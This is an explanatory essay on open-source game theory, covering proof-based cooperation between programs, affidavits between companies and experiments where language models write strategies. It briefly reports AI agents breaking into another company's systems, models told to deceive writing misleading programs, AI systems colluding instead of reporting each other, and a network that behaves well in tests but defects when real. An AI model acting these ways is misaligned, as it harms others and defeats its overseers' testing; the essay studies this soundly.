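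Some companies have also stopped work without an agreement. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). This is evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI could trace the danger to its own agents, which gave it a strong reason to act. In the Production Web, no company has such a reason, because each company's systems seem to be working well.

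McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Critch's story depends on automated companies pulling ahead of the rest, which these figures don't yet show. Companies may be adopting agents because they expect an advantage or fear missing one, which would still put pressure on their rivals.

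Automation has gone furthest among the companies that build AI, and its order there so far resembles the engineering-first version of Critch's Production Web. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September the company reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Both figures come from Anthropic itself and describe work inside one company, whereas the Production Web consists of automated companies trading with one another.

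According to Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents also still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. While agents need this much help, a company that drops its reviews to gain speed will also complete fewer tasks successfully. The pressure that Critch described should grow as agents need less help, because reviews will then take time without usually changing the result.

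## Institutions and AI agents that can inspect one another

The boards in Critch's Production Web each wished the others would keep reviewing their machines' decisions, but they couldn't reach an agreement. In 2022 Critch returned to open-source games with two CHAI colleagues, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, this time treating the programs as models of companies and states as well as of software. They noted that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. They asked which internal rules would lead such institutions to cooperate, and found that people who guess the answer usually get it wrong.

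### Proofs of cooperation and proofs of defection

The 2022 paper renames FairBot(*k*) as DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CUPOD(*k*), "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD(*k*) searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

CUPOD is in one sense kinder than DUPOC. It defects only after finding a proof that its opponent will defect, and if the proof system proves only true things, the opponent then does defect. So CUPOD never exploits anyone, and its designer never gets 3. By the same argument, DUPOC's designer never gets 0. Many readers therefore expect two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two DUPOCs.

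Two copies of CUPOD(10) both cooperate and get 2 each, because no proof about an opponent fits into 10 characters. Once the limit on proof length is large enough, each copy finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect and get 1 each.

The theorem that shows two DUPOCs cooperate also shows that two CUPODs defect. Let *p* be the statement "CUPOD(*k*) defects against its copy". If *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies find it and defect, so *p* is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system proves "if *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*". The limited version of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of *p* for every large enough *k*. The same argument works with "DUPOC" in place of "CUPOD" and "cooperates" in place of "defects". In both cases, the copies make the move that requires a proof instead of their default move.

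Critch and colleagues describe three mistakes people make when predicting what two DUPOCs will do. Some look for a smaller version of the problem, as they would in a game with many rounds, but the programs' moves don't depend on one. Others notice that either outcome would be consistent and conclude that nothing determines which one occurs, although a program that always stops has to make some move. The most common mistake is to think that one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on forever, and to conclude that no finite proof could do this. This is mainly why about 95 percent of the computer scientists in Critch's informal poll wrongly expected both programs to defect.

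When DUPOC meets CUPOD, neither program's prediction is self-fulfilling, because DUPOC searches for a proof of cooperation and CUPOD for a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The symmetry between the programs supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it. If mirror-image programs make opposite moves, DUPOC must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But the proof system itself need not be symmetrical. A proof about cooperation might be slightly longer than the matching proof about defection, so one search could succeed while the other failed.

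Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. One of its axioms is that one move stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two moves throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. As a result, the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves. This proves the conjecture for this system, whatever the limit. The table gives the payoff to the designer of the program in each row when the limits are large.

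| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer who had to choose between the two programs should choose DUPOC, which does at least as well against all four opponents.

The 2022 paper gave a wrong answer about one of its own programs, DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. An exercise marked "easy" asked what happens when DIMCID meets a program that always cooperates, and the paper's answer was that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID, given a large enough limit, defects against everybody. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true when I don't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the implication DIMCID is searching for, and DIMCID would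 defect. This makes "DIMCID defects" another self-fulfilling statement, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, whatever the opponent's code.

The designer presumably meant DIMCID to defect only against opponents that would take advantage of it, but the logical "if" doesn't express that. A commenter on Critch's 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* had a similar complaint about this whole way of cooperating, and wanted agents to work out how their actions affect the opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it. DUPOC cooperates because a proof exists, without evaluating what would happen if it acted differently.

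### Cooperating with high probability

Critch and colleagues also wanted to show that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic. In a probabilistic version of DUPOC, the program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. It cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. When *q* is at least one half and the limit is large, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1.

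The bound comes from adding the two programs' probabilities of defecting. Each is at most 1 − *q*, so the probability that at least one program defects is at most 2(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.95, the probability of mutual cooperation is at least 0.9. If the programs randomise independently, the bound rises slightly, to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

Neither designer can gain by making their program cooperate slightly less often. If the programs randomise independently, each gets 1.95 on average. A program that cooperated less than 95 percent of the time would fail the other's test. The other would then always defect, so the first would get at most 1.

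In this result, the two programs read each other's code perfectly, and only their final moves are random. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a company that doubts whether it has understood its partner's rules, though Critch and colleagues suggest that the result might extend to institutions that can see each other only imperfectly.

### An affidavit for companies

To apply the DUPOC result to institutions, Critch and colleagues wrote a model document that they call a cooperative affidavit. Suppose that two airlines could share reports of their own near misses. Each would learn from the other's reports and be embarrassed by its own, so each is tempted to read without sharing. Both airlines first adopt the policy of sharing once they conclude that the other will share. Their representatives then inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, attach the findings, and sign a statement with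 this argument:

1. The statement and the attached findings are a self-fulfilling prediction that both airlines will share.
2. People at both airlines can read them and can therefore tell that the other airline will share.
3. Each airline's policy is to share once it concludes this.
4. So both airlines will share.

The affidavit has no penalties, so it isn't a contract. It only triggers policies that the airlines have already adopted. Critch and colleagues admit that the argument is circular, but reply that their theorem shows some circular arguments about limited reasoners are valid.

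The affidavit is modelled on a simple proof that the authors conjectured to exist, which would begin by stating "This proof is a proof of *C*" and go on to conclude *C*. The proof they actually had uses a separate sentence that refers to itself, and they found it hard to relate to anything the agents do. In 2022, the affidavit's logic therefore rested on a conjecture as well as on an analogy.

Based on the companion result about CUPOD, Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings first adopt DUPOC-like policies. Some institutions cooperate only because they don't know enough about each other to predict a betrayal. If they open their records, each may discover that the other is ready to defect, and both will then defect.

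### How well a company resembles a program

A program's source code determines what it will do, but a company's bylaws determine only a small part of what the company does. The affidavit therefore also mentions culture and staff, which are harder to inspect and easier to change. A new chief executive can ignore a policy the day after the inspectors leave, whereas the programs in the theorem cannot change after their opponents have read them.

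For companies, the counterpart of a proof is an inspection report together with the reasoning from it to a conclusion. The counterpart of the limit on proof length is the time and money a company is willing to spend on the inspection. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds its proof within the limit, so opponents also benefit from being easy to analyse. It defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled for it to find the proof. A company with a tangled structure could lose partners in the same way, even if it would have treated them well.

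Soundness, the requirement that the system proves only true things, is the hardest part to match. Suppose that a fraction *e* of favourable inspection reports are wrong, and that a company cooperates whenever it gets a favourable report. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, its expected payoff is 2(1 − *e*), or 1.8 if 10 percent of the reports are wrong. If it never cooperated, and its partner could tell, it would get 1, so cooperating is better as long as fewer than half of the favourable reports are wrong. The danger is that errors won't be random, because the companies with the most to gain from a betrayal will work hardest to pass the inspection.

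Duclaux and colleagues study programs that see only part of what their opponents are. They prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. An inspection therefore helps only if it covers the things a company would have to change to cheat. Reading a company's bylaws, for example, doesn't help if the company can betray a partner without changing them.

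They also ran simulations to find out how much partial information is enough for cooperation. Each of eight programs received a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with was above some threshold, with a higher threshold meaning more caution. With a threshold of 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behaviour, there was no fully cooperative equilibrium when the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 percent such an equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 0.5, 14 percent was enough, while a threshold of 1 required complete information. The numbers depend on the eight programs, but the results suggest that cautious institutions need to see much more of each other than trusting ones do.

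Another difference is that DUPOC's cooperation doesn't depend on what anyone expects. Once its limit is large enough, the proof of cooperation exists and the search will find it. Nothing comparable forces the directors of an airline to a conclusion. If they suspect that the other airline won't find the affidavit convincing, they may reasonably hold back, and the other airline may do the same. The belief that they will share and the belief that they won't would then both be self-fulfilling. An affidavit could still help by making the good outcome the obvious one to expect, but a well-timed phone call between the two chief executives might do the same.

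Critch and colleagues compare their results to self-fulfilling prophecies that social scientists have studied, such as currency crises, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who warned that it is very hard to tell a crisis that needn't have happened from one that was inevitable. Anyone who wanted to know whether an affidavit worked would have the same problem, because two airlines that take the trouble to inspect each other and sign one may have been willing to share anyway.

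Critch and colleagues' best argument for taking the analogy seriously comes from ordinary game theory. In a game that people play only once, a Nash equilibrium requires each player to have correct expectations about the others, and players usually need some communication to form those expectations. Critch and colleagues ask why players who understand each other that well don't use the same channels to reveal commitments and reach a better outcome. One answer is that predicting a move takes less access than verifying a commitment. A shop can correctly expect a rival to keep its prices low without seeing any of the rival's internal rules. The argument is more convincing for institutions that already show each other their internal records, such as companies negotiating a merger.

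Outsiders may also prefer that some institutions not cooperate. The method that lets airlines share safety reports would also let them fix ticket prices. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as collusion throughout their paper because they are considering AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour.

### Progress on the open problems

Of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper, the one about a simpler proof of Löb's theorem matters most for the affidavit. Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a closely related result, a shorter proof of group cooperation. But that proof rests on Payor's lemma, which requires agents that search for a particular kind of statement and doesn't prove Löb's theorem. The post therefore offers a different way to reach cooperation and leaves the original conjecture open.

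Payor's lemma also needs fewer rules than Löb's theorem. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, its proof uses only two. Whatever the system proves, it can also prove to be provable, and if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion. Löb's theorem also requires the system to be able to check its own proofs from the inside, and when proofs are limited in length, someone has to work out how long those checks are. The post also claims a version of the lemma for uncertain reasoners, but its author later qualified the claim.

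*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a follow-up to Critch's post, offers five related designs. In the first, Alice cooperates if she can prove that her cooperation implies Bob's, and Bob cooperates if he can prove that Alice will. This works only if Bob can rule out that Alice cooperates for reasons he can't verify. The author later added that the designs may be closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed. None of the designs limits the length of proofs the way a real program must.

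Duclaux and colleagues extended the work on limited proofs and wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof from the inside takes at most some fixed multiple of the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still small enough for the cooperation theorem. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code. Lean checks their proofs, but people still have to check that the ten underlying definitions mean what they should.

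They also built a version of PrudentBot with limited searches. Its proofs that the opponent cooperates and that the opponent defects against a constant defector must now each fit within *k* characters, and the second may not fit. DUPOC, for example, defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To show this, PrudentBot must prove that a search through every proof of up to *k* characters will fail, and that proof may itself be longer than *k*. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by running the second test in a stronger proof system. Logicians don't know whether the failure can be proved in about *k* characters.

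If they are, the limited PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy. If they aren't, it defects against both, and two PrudentBots do no better than two programs that always defect. A limited PrudentBot exists, which Critch and colleagues had asked about, but nobody yet knows whether it does what people wanted PrudentBot to do. Duclaux and colleagues worked out a full set of outcomes for the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and 9 of those outcomes depend on the same question. Until it is settled, they also can't say what CUPOD does against a program that cooperates if its own cooperation provably implies the opponent's.

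Critch and colleagues had hoped that somebody would get two DUPOCs to run and cooperate on an ordinary computer. In the Lean project, Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do instead of running them, because the search, though finite, would be impractical to carry out.

They did begin to study whether DUPOC would spread through a population. In a simulation, programs from a set of eight met at random with full access to each other's code, and those that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with a program that always cooperates and a version of tit for tat. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of cases ended in full cooperation. The simulation did not penalize programs for the time they spent searching, which would count against DUPOC in practice.

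### Running the other program instead

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, which stops two copies from running each other forever. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

If ε = 0.05 and two copies meet, each run has a 95 percent chance of starting another, so the chain averages 20 runs and ends when one of the programs cooperates without looking. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. If the programs are short, this takes a fraction of a second, whereas DUPOC's simple search would take longer than anybody could wait.

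The drawback is that the program can sometimes be exploited. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates 5 percent of the time, so its designer gets 0.95 on average and the defector gets 1.10. But an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1.1 + 0.9*p*, which reaches its maximum of 2 when *p* is 1, so two copies of the program are still a program equilibrium.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that such programs in effect play a repeated game inside a single move. The run that ends the chain is the first round, and each program above it responds to the round before. The program described here plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the previous move, but other strategies for repeated games can replace tit for tat.

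This fails with three or more players. A program that has to run two opponents starts on average 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new runs, each of those starts another 1.9, and ten levels down there are more than 600. The runs stop multiplying only if each program skips the check at least half the time, but then it cooperates with defectors about half the time. Critch's 2023 argument covers groups of any size, but only for programs that search for proofs.

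Critch and colleagues replied to Oesterheld that a well-ordered proof search could be faster than simulation, since a single self-referring proof can replace the whole chain of simulations. This is plausible, but simulation has the advantage that people can already run it. Duclaux and colleagues see less conflict between the two approaches, because a completed run of a program is a proof of what the program does.

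### Language models that read and write strategies

Large language models can judge a program by reading it, without a formal proof or a complete simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

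The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It still got 84 percent after the researchers had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their names. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40 to 80 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better. But the task is much easier than predicting DUPOC, because the opponent is fixed and doesn't read anyone's code, so the test involves nothing like the circular reasoning that most people in Critch's poll got wrong.

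In a second experiment, copies of one model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, each copy described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The programs, which could read each other's code, then played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes one of their coins. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's last one.

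Some models were told simply to maximise their own score. A second, cooperative group was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was told to use deception where it helped. All three groups generally scored best against the cooperative models, which the other two exploited moderately. The deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents, although they tried to exploit them more often and were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead.

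Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which types would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. These forecasts rest on a single model and ten runs for each pairing, so they are best taken as a demonstration of the method.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat that responded to the opponent's moves. The models still read each other's programs between games and reacted to them, and more than 90 percent of later programs had some connection to the opponent's previous one. The experiment provides limited evidence about program equilibrium because players who meet for ten rounds can reward and punish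 each other without seeing any code, whereas in the game that Tennenholtz and Critch studied, players move only once and reading code is the only way to cooperate.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently had a language model read the opponent's program and write the best reply to it. Their method improves the reply over several attempts, using its score in the game and tests of whether the code runs properly. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid. Coordination problems are an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players want much the same thing and need to find a way to do it together.

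### Whether a neural network's weights count as code

People can read the programs in these experiments, but the models that write them are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights. Duclaux and colleagues list model weights, alongside company bylaws and constitutions, among the things that could serve as programs. They are right in principle, because the weights and the software that runs them determine how a network responds, apart from any deliberate randomness. Statements about its behaviour are therefore true or false and could have proofs.

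Lin and colleagues explain that feeding one network's weights into another is of little use in practice. It would take too much computation, and the weights have no clear meaning, partly because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues also expect that researchers will need better tools for understanding what happens inside networks before agents could reason about each other in this way.

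Tennenholtz's copy-matching program would work on a neural network's weights, because comparing two files requires no understanding of either. Two copies of the same model could confirm that they are identical and then cooperate. But any further training changes the file, so the method is even more fragile for networks than for short programs. DUPOC has to prove things about its opponent, and nobody can prove such things about a large network's choices in a negotiation.

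Running the network on test cases is easier, but then the theorem about undetectable changes applies. A network that can tell a test from a real negotiation can cooperate in every test and defect in real negotiations, and its test results would be the same as those of a network that always cooperates. Testers would need cases that the network can't distinguish from real negotiations.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem by having the network write a short program that makes the moves. Other parties can read, test and perhaps formally verify that program, although the researchers didn't try formal verification. This is sensible for a single deal. But the models in the experiment wrote a new program at every stage, so a partner who has verified one program still knows little about what the same model will write for the next deal.
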